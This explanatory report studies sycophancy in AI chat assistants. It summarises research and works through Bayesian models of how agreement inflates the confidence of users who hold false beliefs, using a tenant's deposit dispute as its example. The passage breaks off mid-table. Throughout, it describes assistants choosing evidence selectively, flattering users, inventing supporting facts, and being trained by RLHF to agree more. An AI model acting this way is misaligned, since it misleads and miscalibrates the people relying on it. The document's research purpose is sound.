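# Feedback loops between sycophantic AI models and overconfident users in joint decisions

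## How a confident user and an agreeable assistant can reinforce each other

In AI research, sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or validate a user because of what the user believes or wants, rather than because of the evidence. These assistants are chatbots that run on large language models, which learn to write from very large collections of text and are then trained further on people's judgements of their answers. When someone brings a mistaken belief to such an assistant, it may agree. The person may then take the agreement as confirmation, hold the belief more firmly, and come to prefer the assistant that agreed. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, compare the extreme form of this feedback loop to a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. Milder forms of the loop could affect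 ordinary decisions.

Suppose a tenant painted one wall of a rented flat dark blue and, on moving out, learns that the landlord will keep part of the deposit to repaint it. The tenant thinks this is unlawful and asks a chatbot before deciding whether to contest it. In a joint decision like this one, a person exchanges judgements with an AI assistant and then makes the final choice.

### What counts as sycophancy

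Suppose the chatbot answers that landlords may not charge for ordinary wear. This is true where the tenant lives, but the chatbot omits that the law there does not treat a change of colour as ordinary wear. This is selective evidence, the part of sycophancy that involves choosing facts or examples that fit the user's view, even if all of them are true. The chatbot may also open by praising the tenant for knowing their rights. This is validation, which means praise and affirmation without new evidence.

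An assistant's one-sided presentation of facts and its validation of the user seem to have different effects. Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. The one-sided presentation of facts accounted for the rise in people's certainty, while validation accounted for how much they enjoyed the conversation. Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, similarly treat echoing a false claim and flattering the person who made it as separate model behaviours.

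Agreement is not a fault in itself. If the tenant had left only faint scuff marks, the chatbot should have said that the tenant was right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore count agreement as sycophancy only when the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Researchers differ on whether the user must also be wrong about a fact. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study the narrow case, in which the assistant endorses a false belief. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) uses a wider definition, under which an answer can be sycophantic without any factual error if affirming the user displaces independent judgement. The narrow definition is easier to score, but the wider one is better for identifying answers like the one the tenant received, in which every sentence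 is true.

Sycophancy also differs from ignorance. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) ask a model each question twice, once neutrally and once with a user's wrong belief added, such as "I think the answer is X". An error is sycophantic if it matches the user's belief and appears only when the user has stated it. An error that appears both times is an ordinary error. The term "sycophancy" doesn't imply a motive. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Alignment Without Understanding* that a human flatterer seeks some advantage, whereas the same behaviour in an AI system results from its training data, training objectives and design.

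Rates of sycophancy from different studies are hard to compare. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) notes that some researchers have measured agreement with false claims, while others have measured endorsement of users' actions in personal conflicts, support for their political views, or failure to question how they framed a situation.

### Confidence, reliance and the worth of a second opinion

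Overconfident people are surer of their answers than their accuracy warrants. Someone who feels 90% sure of each of a hundred answers but gets 76 right is overconfident by 14 percentage points. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy, so this person is poorly calibrated even if 76 is a good score.

Reliance is how far a person's final decision follows the assistant's advice, and it can be too high or too low. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets from fields such as skin-cancer diagnosis and detecting faked videos. When the AI disagreed with a person and was right, people adopted its answer in only 34% of cases. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own correct answer in 80%. People mostly kept their first answer, and someone who does this misses a good deal of correct advice even from an adviser who never flatters.

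How much evidence an adviser's agreement provides depends on which questions the adviser gets wrong. Independent advice is formed without regard to what the user already believes. Suppose the tenant answers 70% of yes/no questions of this kind correctly, and an independent adviser answers 80% correctly. If their errors are unrelated, both are right in 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of cases and both are wrong in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%, so they agree in 62%. When they agree, the tenant's chance of being right is 56/62, or about 90%, up from 70% before hearing the advice. The full gain depends on the adviser being no less accurate on the questions that the tenant gets wrong.

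Now put in the adviser's place an assistant that simply agrees 60% of the time and judges independently the other 40%. When the tenant is right, it agrees in 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 92% of cases. When the tenant is wrong, it still agrees in 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 68%. Agreement now hardly separates good answers from bad ones:

0.7 × 0.92 / (0.7 × 0.92 + 0.3 × 0.68) ≈ 76%

A tenant who thinks this assistant is an independent adviser will feel 90% sure but be right 76% of the time, which makes them overconfident by about 14 points. The assistant also objects to only 32% of the tenant's mistakes (0.4 × 0.8), while the independent adviser would object to 80%.

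| How often the assistant simply agrees | Chance that the tenant is right, given agreement | Share of the tenant's mistakes that draw an objection | Final accuracy if the tenant yields to every objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| 60% of the time | 76% | 32% | 74% |
| 80% of the time | 73% | 16% | 72% |
| Always | 70% | 0% | 70% |

After an objection, the tenant's chance of being right is 37% with either adviser, because every objection comes from an independent judgement. The sycophantic assistant just objects less often. As the last column shows, a tenant who consults the 60% assistant and gives way whenever it objects is right 74% of the time, compared with 70% for a tenant who asks nobody. The same assistant can improve decisions and damage calibration at once, so an experiment that measures only accuracy, or only confidence, may miss one of these effects.

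Knowing about the assistant's tendency to agree helps only partly. A tenant who knew the 60% figure would feel 76% sure after the assistant agreed, and would not be overconfident. But the tenant still wouldn't hear the objections the assistant left out.

Asking again helps little if the answers share the same errors. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) starts from an eighteenth-century result on majority votes. If K independent advisers are each right with probability p and wrong with probability q = 1 − p, a unanimous verdict is correct with probability 1/(1 + (q/p)^K). For three advisers who are each right 80% of the time, that is over 98%. When advisers tend to make the same errors, unanimous mistakes can become more common than the formula predicts, and a user cannot distinguish them from unanimous successes by the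 verdicts alone. The same problem arises when a user tells three chatbots "I'm sure this is illegal" before getting their answers. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025), a study of medical AI systems in which several agents discuss a case, concludes that a later agent's agreement gives assurance only if that agent has gone back to the source material and added something of its own.

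### Three links and three speeds

So far we have treated the assistant's tendency to agree as a fixed number. A feedback loop arises when the user's confidence and the assistant's answers change each other, and three links make that possible.

In one part of the feedback loop, the user's stated belief influences the assistant's reply. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) measured this influence in a model used as released, with no instructions about how agreeable to be. On one benchmark of opinion questions, the model agreed with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% when it was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement.

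In the confidence link, the assistant's reply affects how certain the user is. The effect of one-sided facts in experiments by Rathje and colleagues is evidence for this link. In the approval link, the user's approval affects which assistant people use or which one developers train. In the experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that a single interaction with a sycophantic model left people more certain that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it, but people still trusted and preferred that model.

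These links operate at very different speeds. The fast loop runs within a conversation. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) breaks one round of it into four steps: the user voices an opinion, the chatbot has several relevant facts to draw on, it mentions one, and the user adjusts the belief and speaks again. The tenant, who first asked whether the deduction was lawful, might next ask how to word a letter demanding the full deposit, without returning to the original question.

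The slow loop develops as a person keeps using the chatbot. The tenant returns with the next dispute, a little more confident in their legal instincts and fonder of the chatbot. By then the chatbot may have a stored profile of the tenant, which can make it more likely to agree with them. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points.

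The training loop runs across model versions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, whose scores stand in for human approval. They then train the assistant to produce answers that score highly. If the people who compare answers favour agreeable ones, the next version may agree more, including with users who never rated anything. Many mild preferences for pleasant answers could be enough to drive this loop, even if no user and assistant reinforce each other within a conversation.

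A loop works only if every link in it holds. The fast loop needs the answer link and the confidence link, and the slow loop and the training loop also need the approval link. Even when every link holds, the effect may stay small. Suppose one slanted answer raises the tenant's confidence by 10 points. The tenant then words the next message more confidently and gets a more slanted answer, which adds 5 points, and each further round adds half as much as the one before. The total increase approaches 20 points. Confidence levels off in this way unless each increase leads to another at least as large.

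In *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), Mehta, Moore and colleagues studied chat logs from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. In their account, the influence of delusional messages builds up when one message's effect lasts until the next. If the effect fades sooner, the exchange tends to dampen itself. Where the effect depends on how strong the false belief already is, the loop can have a tipping point, a strength above which the next exchange is expected to strengthen the belief further. In the mathematical model of *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), both the assistant's sycophancy and the user's desire for validation strengthen the loop, so a change in either can weaken it.

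### Three views of the loop

Batista and Griffiths (2026) argue in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that agreement misleads even users who reason flawlessly. In their account, a user who assumes that examples chosen to fit a hypothesis are a fair sample will become more confident in the hypothesis without getting closer to the truth.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) think that users mostly recognise when an assistant slants its arguments towards their views, and still use the information it gives. In their experiment with 1,500 people, a default assistant gave more arguments for whatever a participant already leaned towards. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together than those in a control group that made the same decisions without an assistant.

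On the third view, training on user approval is the strongest part of the loop. Shapira and colleagues show that a bias towards agreement in people's ratings can pass into the reward model, and that training the assistant to maximize that reward can then make it agree with false beliefs more often.

The first two views differ on what users assume about the assistant, and so on whether the tenant who hears "you're right" feels 90% sure or closer to 76%. They also differ on whether users are less likely to be talked out of a mistake they state confidently, and on whether joint decisions are worse than decisions made alone. The training view depends more on what people reward, and the early evidence on that is mixed. Naveed and Fain found that users were less satisfied with the more accurate assistant than with the default one, while Conlon and Schwardmann found that making an already sycophantic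 assistant more so lowered how useful people thought it was. None of the three views settles whether errors and confidence keep growing as people return to the same assistant for months or level off after the first few conversations.

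## The view that agreement misleads even rational users

On this view, people can become more confident in something false because they mistake facts a chatbot picked to suit them for a fair sample, even if they are neither lazy nor too keen to be right.

In this argument, "rational" means only that the user follows Bayes' rule, under which the new belief in a hypothesis is proportional to the old belief times the probability of the new evidence if the hypothesis is true. To apply the rule, the user has to assume something about how the evidence reached them. If that assumption is wrong, the user can get a bad answer even when the calculation is correct.

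### Evidence drawn from the user's own hypothesis

Batista and Griffiths consider a person who has seen some data, d₀, and holds a belief p(h|d₀) in each of several explanations h. The person picks one explanation, h*, with probability equal to their belief in it, and tells the assistant which one they picked. The assistant replies with another piece of data, d₁.

If the advice is independent, the assistant ignores h* and draws d₁ from the process that really generates the data. Each reply d multiplies the person's belief in h by p(d|h), which adds log p(d|h) to the logarithm of that belief, and all the beliefs are then rescaled to sum to 1. Over many replies, the average addition settles to a fixed value, which is highest for the explanation whose predictions come closest to what really happens. That explanation's lead grows as replies accumulate and eventually outweighs the person's initial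 beliefs. If the true explanation is among the candidates, belief in it approaches 100%.

A sycophantic assistant instead draws d₁ from p(d|h*), the data to expect if the user were right. The user doesn't know this and updates as usual:

p(h|d₀,d₁) = p(d₁|h) p(h|d₀) / Σ p(d₁|h′) p(h′|d₀)

The sum runs over all the explanations h′. In a large group of people who all started with the same beliefs, a fraction p(h*|d₀) names each h*, and those people see d₁ with probability p(d₁|h*). The fraction of the whole group that sees d₁ is therefore Σ p(d₁|h*) p(h*|d₀), which equals the denominator above. The group's average belief in h is the updated belief times this fraction, summed over every possible d₁. The fraction cancels the denominator, leaving p(d₁|h) p(h|d₀) summed over d₁. Since p(d₁|h) sums to 1 over all possible d₁, the average is p(h|d₀), the belief the group began with.

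Individual members' beliefs do change. A person who sticks with h* keeps receiving data drawn from h*, so they end up believing h*, by the same argument that showed they would reach the truth under independent advice.

An example with invented numbers shows both effects. Suppose 100 people see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them. Each gives a 70% probability to "even numbers that rise by two" and 30% to the true rule, "any even numbers". One in ten triples of even numbers happens to rise by two. About 70 people name the narrow rule, and the assistant shows each of them a triple that fits it, such as 8-10-12. Their belief in the narrow rule rises to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1), or 96%. The other 30 name the true rule. Of these, 27 see a triple that breaks the narrow rule and drop it, while three see one that happens to fit it and also rise to 96%. The average belief in the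 narrow rule is still 70%, but 73 people are now nearly certain of something false. If the assistant had drawn its triples from the true rule for everyone, about 90 of the 100 would have dropped the narrow rule after one example.

The unchanged average depends on people naming explanations in proportion to their belief. The result would have been worse if all 100 had named the rule they thought more likely, because they would all have ended up 96% sure of the wrong one.

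### The number-rule experiment

To test the prediction, Batista and Griffiths gave 557 people online a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Everyone first saw the triple 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind it, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the guess was to be right. An assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then showed a new triple, and the person guessed and rated again, for three rounds. The true rule was that all three numbers were even. The groups differed in how the assistant chose its triples.

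| How the assistant chose its triples | Found the rule | Change in confidence from first to third round |
|---|---|---|
| From a preset list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To break the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| However the default assistant chose them | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

In a fifth group, the assistant was told to praise people's thinking enthusiastically but was not told which triples to show. In that group, 11.8% of people found the rule.

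The clearest result is that people who saw random triples, chosen without regard to their guess, found the rule five times as often as people who used the default assistant. They also lost most of their confidence, which was reasonable, since about 70% of them were still wrong. Confidence rose slightly among people who used the default assistant, though only about one in seventeen of them found the rule.

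Independent examples also did better than contrary ones. A triple like 2-8-14 refutes "rises by two", but someone can switch to "rising even numbers" and still be wrong. Random triples aren't chosen to test any particular guess and may refute several wrong rules at once. An assistant that objected to everything would therefore be a poor substitute for independent advice.

In the comparison closest to the theory, people who saw triples that fitted their guess found the rule less often than people who saw triples that broke it, but the gap of 5.7 points was not statistically significant. There was much stronger evidence of an effect on confidence. Among people who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points in the group that saw fitting triples and fell by 15.8 points in the group that saw contrary ones.

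Dropout also differed between the groups. In the random group, 16.1% of people gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those who saw fitting triples. People whose guesses kept failing may have left. This could distort the confidence figures, but it can hardly explain the difference in discovery. If an extra 16% of the random group had stayed and all failed, about 25% would still have found the rule.

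The default assistant's result is harder to interpret outside the laboratory. The task was abstract, had no stakes, and took most people about five minutes. Batista and Griffiths also point out that the assistant may have treated a stated guess as a request to check it, in which case it was following instructions more than being sycophantic. The experiment also had no comparison group working without AI. People did much worse with the default assistant than with random examples, but they might have done just as badly alone. Wason's original participants, who had no assistant, mostly proposed triples that fitted their own guess.

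### A hundred rounds of conversation

Chandra and colleagues simulate conversations about a question with two possible answers, one true and one false. The user begins with 50% belief in each. Each round, the user states one of the answers, with probability equal to their current belief in it. The assistant then looks at two facts. Each fact independently favours the true answer with probability 3/5 and the false one with probability 2/5. The assistant reports one fact, and the user updates by Bayes' rule.

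The sycophancy rate is the share of replies in which the assistant tries to please the user. In these replies, it makes whatever claim would most strengthen the opinion the user has just voiced, even if it has to invent a fact. In the others, it picks one of the two facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion, and reports it truthfully. A naive user assumes that every reply is of this second kind.

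Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven sycophancy rates, from 0 to 100%, and counted how often the user ever became at least 99% sure of the false answer. With no sycophancy, this hardly ever happened. A rate of 10% was enough to raise the frequency significantly, and when every reply was sycophantic, half of the naive users reached 99% confidence in the false answer. Fully sycophantic replies give the user no information about the world, so the user tends to settle on whichever opinion comes up first.

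The assistant in this model backs the user's latest opinion without any plan to persuade, and the spiral comes from the user's reaction. To isolate this effect, the researchers also simulated an assistant that made up facts at random, regardless of what the user had said. That assistant misled some users too, but fewer at every rate.

They then barred the assistant from inventing facts, so it could only choose which of the two true facts to mention. Naive users went wrong much less often, but the frequency still rose with the sycophancy rate and was again significantly above the baseline when that rate was 10%.

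### Where a false belief starts to feed itself

The following calculation, made for this report using the parameters of Chandra and colleagues, gives the model's tipping point, above which a false belief is expected to grow.

A naive user assumes that a fact favouring an answer is 3/5 ÷ 2/5 = 1.5 times as likely if that answer is true as if it is false. Each reply therefore multiplies or divides the user's odds on the false answer by 1.5, and opposite replies cancel out. To go from 50% to 99% confidence in the false answer, the user's odds must rise from 1 to 99. This takes twelve net replies in favour of that answer, since eleven give odds of about 86 and twelve give about 130.

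Now let q be the user's belief in the false answer, and suppose that the assistant is truthful but sycophantic in every reply. With probability q the user voices the false answer. The assistant can support it unless both facts favour the truth, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. With probability 1 − q the user voices the true answer, and the reply favours the false one only if both facts do, which has probability 0.4² = 0.16. The chance that the next reply favours the false answer is

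0.64q + 0.16(1 − q) = 0.16 + 0.48q

The chance that the reply favours the false answer is more than one half when q is above 0.34/0.48, or about 71%. A user who is 60% sure of the false answer can therefore expect the next reply to weaken that belief, even though the assistant agrees as far as it can, while a user who is 80% sure can expect the reply to strengthen it. If the assistant invents facts freely, its reply always matches the opinion the user voices, so the chance equals q and the threshold is 50%.

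When the truthful assistant is sycophantic in only a share s of its replies, and its other replies favour the false answer 40% of the time, the tipping point rises to 0.5 + 0.208/s. If s is below about 0.42, this exceeds 100%, so there is no tipping point. For the inventing assistant, the tipping point is 0.4 + 0.1/s, and it disappears if s is below about 0.17.

"Expected" here refers to the odds, where a reply for the false answer and a reply against it count equally. Averaging the probability itself gives a different threshold. A user who is already 90% sure has much less room to rise than to fall, so with the fully sycophantic truthful assistant the average probability grows only above about 86%.

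The next table also shows the chance that a naive user who starts at 50% ever becomes 99% sure of the false answer. The percentages assume no limit on the length of the conversation, so they are upper limits on the chance of this happening within 100 rounds.

| Share of replies that are sycophantic | Truthful assistant: tipping point | Truthful assistant: users who reach 99% | Inventing assistant: tipping point | Inventing assistant: users who reach 99% |
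|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 0.8% | none | 0.8% |
| 40% | none | 5% | 65% | 25% |
| 50% | 92% | 6% | 60% | 31% |
| 70% | 80% | 10% | 54% | 40% |
| 100% | 71% | 15% | 50% | 50% |

Chandra and colleagues roughly estimate the sycophancy of leading models at 50% to 70%, based on other researchers' measurements. According to the table, a truthful assistant in that range would mislead between one in sixteen and one in ten naive users.

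The row for 40% shows that spirals don't require a tipping point. With a truthful assistant at that rate, every reply is more likely than not to favour the truth, however firmly the user believes the false answer. But replies vary by chance, and a run of misleading ones can move a user twelve steps in the wrong direction. This happens to 0.8% of users even when all the advice is independent. Sycophancy makes such runs harder to recover from. When the user's belief in the false answer is at 50%, the next reply favours that answer 40% of the time. As the belief nears certainty, the figure rises to almost 50%, so the replies do little to move the user back towards the truth.

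How much protection truthfulness gives depends heavily on how many facts the assistant can choose from. Chandra and colleagues set this number at two for convenience of simulation. Often both facts favour the truth, and then a truthful assistant has to contradict a mistaken user. With five facts, it would fail to find one that supports the user's mistaken view only 8% of the time (0.6⁵), and the tipping point under full sycophancy would fall from 71% to 54%. With ten, the tipping point would be 50.3%, almost the same as for an assistant that makes things up. On most questions, a real assistant has far more than ten facts to choose from.

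### Users who know about the slant

The results so far are for naive users, but Chandra and colleagues also simulated informed users, who know that the assistant may be sycophantic. They know exactly how it picks a sycophantic reply but not how often it does so. They start by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and after each reply they revise their beliefs about both the assistant and the question.

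Informed users adopted the false belief far less often at every sycophancy rate. With an inventing assistant, they still did so significantly more often than the baseline at rates between 10% and 50%. The danger shrank at rates of 60% and above, because heavy sycophancy is easy to detect. An assistant that always agrees does so even when the user changes sides, whereas independent advice contradicts users 40% of the time when they state the true answer and 60% of the time when they state the false one. After enough rounds without an objection, an informed user ignores the replies. That user avoids the false belief but doesn't learn the truth either, and stays close to 50% confidence.

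Combining both measures, a truthful assistant and an informed user, still produced significantly more false certainty than the baseline at sycophancy rates of 20% and above. Informed users also fared worse with the truthful assistant than with the one that invented evidence. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective evidence is harder to detect than invented evidence, and a simple calculation supports them. A truthful assistant that tries to please in every reply still has to contradict the user 16% of the time when they voice the true answer and 36% of the time when they voice the false one. To the user, it therefore looks like a moderately biased adviser who is still worth listening to.

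However, these remaining failures are rare. The marketing news site PPC Land notes that the scale on the paper's chart for informed users stops at 1.5%, while the scale for naive users goes up to 60%. Konigsberg (2026) re-ran the model in *The Sycophancy Externality* and found that, at a high sycophancy rate, about 45% of naive users went wrong and almost no informed users did.

The figure for informed users has to be low, because to go from 50% to 99% confidence in a false answer, a user must see evidence that looks 99 times as likely under that answer as under the true one. If the user's picture of the assistant is correct, evidence that misleading can turn up in at most one conversation in 99. This ceiling of about 1% applies to the average over all the sycophancy rates the user thought possible, so the figure for a single rate can be somewhat higher. Good calibration allows the same error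 rate, since someone who is rightly 99% sure is wrong one time in a hundred. Chandra and colleagues answer that even a tiny increase would affect a great many people when a billion use chatbots. This is a fair point about public health, but it is a much smaller claim than the one about naive users.

So the large effects in both papers come from users who are wrong about the assistant. Conlon and Schwardmann disagree on this point. In their model, which fits their experimental results, people expect the slant and correct for it. The number-rule experiment can't settle the disagreement, because its participants had little reason to think that an assistant in a guessing game would choose examples to suit them. Chandra and colleagues mention earlier studies in which some people who noticed an assistant's flattery became more sceptical, while others accepted or even welcomed it. They also mention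 two users in widely reported delusion cases who came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but kept talking to them.

### More than two answers, outside sources and unspoken beliefs

The simulated question has only two answers, so any fact against one of them supports the other. This helps the mistaken user, because whenever a truthful assistant runs out of facts that support the user's view, it has to report one that favours the truth. Questions with many possible answers lack this safeguard. In the number task, 8-10-12 satisfies both the true rule and the wrong rule "rises by two", and so do endless other triples. A truthful assistant could show these triples forever without contradicting the user.

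The simulated user also learns only from the assistant. In another of the author's own calculations, the user gets one relevant fact from an independent source along with each reply. If the assistant is truthful but sycophantic in every reply, this raises the tipping point from 71% to 92%, and two such facts per reply remove it. If the assistant makes things up, one outside fact per reply raises the tipping point only from 50% to 60%, and it takes five per reply to remove it. A tenant who reads a page of official guidance between questions would be much safer than the simulated user.

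That holds only if the outside facts really are independent. Batista and Griffiths describe earlier research in which people typed their existing belief into a search engine, searching for the health risks of caffeine, for example, instead of its effects, and didn't notice that this slanted the results. The mathematical model in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* also shows how much the origin of the evidence matters. Leaving out random noise, it describes the user's belief by

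dH/dt = aH − Θ(H) − kμ

Here H is the log-odds of the false belief, a is the strength of the loop between user and assistant, and Θ(H) is the user's own tendency to return to their usual view. The last term is the pull of evidence, where μ measures how authentic the sources are and k measures how much weight the user gives them. If μ is large enough, the evidence can reverse even a firmly held false belief. But if the assistant picks true sources to suit the user, μ becomes −bH, where b measures how strongly it does so. The last term then becomes +kbH, so the sources strengthen the loop, and a user who gives them more weight moves further towards the false belief.

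Other people are outside sources too, and Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026) observe in *Teacher Knows It Best* that earlier models left them out. They simulated networks of 1,000 people who each talk to an assistant and are also drawn towards their neighbours' opinions. Without help, the population kept its false belief, but it gave up that belief when a few well-connected "teachers" moved steadily towards the truth. For a fixed effort, a few teachers who learn quickly did better than many who learn slowly, provided that the teachers began with a strong enough version of the same mistake. Ghosh and colleagues assume that the teachers learn the truth and that nobody can talk them out of it. Their result shows that informed friends could break the loop, but not how often people have such friends or listen to them.

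Users may also pass the error on to other people. Konigsberg extended the two-answer model so that, after the chat, the user talks for ten rounds with another person who takes the user for an ordinary honest source. When the assistant had been fully sycophantic, naive users shifted the listener's belief by about 10%. Informed users had 85% to 95% as much effect, although they were hardly ever deluded. But the measure counts any difference from what the listener would have believed if the user had consulted an independent assistant. An informed user who has learned to ignore a sycophantic assistant remains undecided and has little to pass on. Much of the effect is therefore probably due to listeners not learning the truth, rather than to their picking up a false belief.

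Finally, the simulated user voices an opinion in every round. In the chat logs of people who had experienced delusions, Mehta and colleagues found that only 15.3% of users' messages endorsed a delusion. If an assistant can be sycophantic only when there is an opinion to agree with, at most 15.3% of its replies could strengthen the belief in this way, which is below the 17% that even an inventing assistant needs for a tipping point. The comparison is rough, because the logs include messages on unrelated subjects and the AI classifier that labelled them made some errors. But it suggests that the conversations had some other source of persistence.

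In the same study, the chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages, nearly twice as often as the users did. In the statistical model that Mehta and colleagues fitted to the logs, a user's delusional message had a strong effect on the chatbot, but the effect halved in about half a turn. The effect of the chatbot's own delusional messages on its later ones took two and a half turns to halve, and it was the largest influence over whole conversations. These are patterns in the order of messages and don't prove causes. The assistant that Chandra and colleagues model has no memory and responds only to the user's latest opinion. A real assistant receives its earlier answers as input, so a user who mentions a belief once and then moves on to practical questions may keep getting replies that assume the belief is true.

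The results also depend on how simulated users choose what to say. A user who is 70% sure of the false answer voices the true one in 30% of rounds, and in those rounds a sycophantic assistant supports the truth. Real people don't usually switch sides like this. If the user instead always voices the answer they think more likely, 64% of a truthful assistant's sycophantic replies support a false belief, however weak the belief is. Once more than about 42% of replies are sycophantic, the tipping point falls to 50%, and the next reply can be expected to strengthen even a slight leaning towards the wrong answer.

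## The view that users learn from agreeable advice and discount its slant

Conlon and Schwardmann argue that slanted advice can leave people better informed than no advice, because people who have used chatbots may expect them to be agreeable, and an agreeable chatbot can still tell them something they hadn't thought of. Their evidence is a March 2026 experiment, described in the October 2026 version of their paper. Unlike the number-rule experiment, it had a no-AI comparison.

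### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

The experiment used 30 decision tasks from earlier economics research, so that the researchers couldn't choose tasks to suit a particular result. Seven have a correct answer, such as the tax due on an income of $50,000. The others, such as deciding how much of $3 to give to a stranger, depend at least partly on people's preferences or on what someone else does.

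About 1,500 US adults each completed ten of the tasks. After reading a task, they clicked a button to show which way they were leaning, for example towards sending the stranger "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount". In about a third of their tasks, they then decided at once. In another third, they first talked for about three minutes with a default assistant instructed to be friendly and brief. In the rest, they talked with a more sycophantic version that was also instructed to help people feel confident in their leaning. Participants could edit the prepared message that opened each conversation and stated their leaning.

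In this experiment, divergence is the gap between the average final choices of people who leaned opposite ways. Choices diverge if a chat widens this gap compared with no chat, and converge if it narrows it. Conlon and Schwardmann called convergence "depolarization" in an earlier version of the paper. Because the tasks use different units, the researchers divided each choice by the control group's standard deviation, which measures how widely choices varied without AI.

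The researchers measured sycophancy by having another language model read the conversations and mark which arguments the assistant raised. The default assistant was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it favoured the participant's leaning, and about 62% of the arguments it gave were on the participant's side. For the more sycophantic version, the figures were 59 points and 77%.

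The table gives the change that each assistant made compared with no chat, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Default assistant | More sycophantic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the choices of people who leaned opposite ways | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| Gap between their beliefs about which direction was right | −0.07 | +0.12 |
| Size of errors on tasks with a correct answer | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| Certainty on tasks with a correct answer | +0.16 | +0.17 |
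| Certainty on the other tasks | +0.13 | +0.20 |

Without AI, the gap in choices was about 1.03 standard deviations, so the default assistant closed roughly a fifth of it. People on both sides moved towards the middle by similar amounts. The gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, and the change was at least marginally significant in ten of these. It grew by a marginally significant amount in only one task, in which people said how much they would pay for two bags of coffee. With the more sycophantic assistant, the gap was about the same as without a chat.

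Part of the 0.22 narrowing may be an artefact. Three tasks offered only two options, so participants who wavered could only switch to the opposite side, and random switching would narrow the gap. When the researchers measured how certain participants were of their choices in these tasks, instead of the choices themselves, the narrowing fell to between 0.13 and 0.14. This lower range is safer to quote and still clearly different from zero.

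Convergence is less certain in moral decisions than overall. The gap narrowed by 0.07 in tasks with a moral side, which could easily be due to chance, and by 0.16 in the others. The difference between these two figures could also be due to chance.

Of 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic assistant would widen the gap, and only 10.0% expected it to narrow as much as it did, or more. The survey asked about sycophancy just before this forecast, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that this may have made the experts more pessimistic. Most of those who predicted convergence thought that flattery would backfire and make people reconsider. The experiment contradicts this explanation, because the more flattering assistant produced less convergence.

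### Why a slanted conversation can still inform

Although the default assistant's advice was slanted, more than a third of its arguments went against the participant's leaning. One participant, deciding how many tedious counting jobs to do at 25 cents each, leaned towards many. The assistant encouraged this but also warned about fatigue and calculated that all 20 jobs would take 20 to 40 minutes and pay $5. The participant settled on ten.

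Across the default assistant's conversations, choices converged more when it stated more checkable facts or gave a larger share of opposing arguments. In tasks with a correct answer, choices also converged more when it mentioned a number close to that answer. They didn't converge more in longer conversations, so extra time to think is an unlikely explanation. Opposing arguments didn't have more effect when supporting ones came with them, though they would have if praise made criticism easier to accept. These are correlations within one experimental group, but they fit the idea that people were using the information.

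### A user who subtracts the slant

An appendix to the paper sets out a mathematical model of such a user. The user wants to estimate some unknown quantity and starts with an estimate μ. The assistant has evidence of its own, which points to s, but its message m balances accuracy against agreement:

m = s + βd

Here d is +1 for a user who leans upwards and −1 for one who leans downwards, and β is the size of the slant. The user doesn't know β exactly but expects it to be β̄ on average. A rational user subtracts the expected slant and then takes a weighted average of the corrected message and the first estimate:

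a = (1 − w)μ + w(m − β̄d)

The weight w is the variance of the user's own uncertainty, divided by the sum of that variance, the variance of the errors in the assistant's evidence and the variance of the slant. Users therefore give the advice less weight if the slant is hard to predict. If two users who lean opposite ways start with estimates that are G apart, the advice changes the gap between them by

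w[2(β − β̄) − G]

When the slant is as large as users expect, the first term is zero and the gap shrinks by the fraction w, regardless of the slant's size. Users in this model know the average slant from the start, whereas the informed users simulated by Chandra and colleagues had to work out from the replies how often the assistant was sycophantic.

Suppose two tenants have the same dispute over a £1,000 deposit. One expects to get £700 back and the other £300. The chatbot's evidence points to £450, but it shifts its answer by £100 towards each tenant's estimate, so one hears £550 and the other £350. Both tenants know about the shift and correct the figure to £450. If they give the corrected advice and their own estimates equal weight, they end up at £575 and £375. The gap between them halves from £400 to £200, as it would with an assistant they knew to be impartial.

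The next table shows what happens when the tenants' expectations are wrong.

| Actual slant | Slant the tenants expect | What the chatbot tells them | Their final estimates | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
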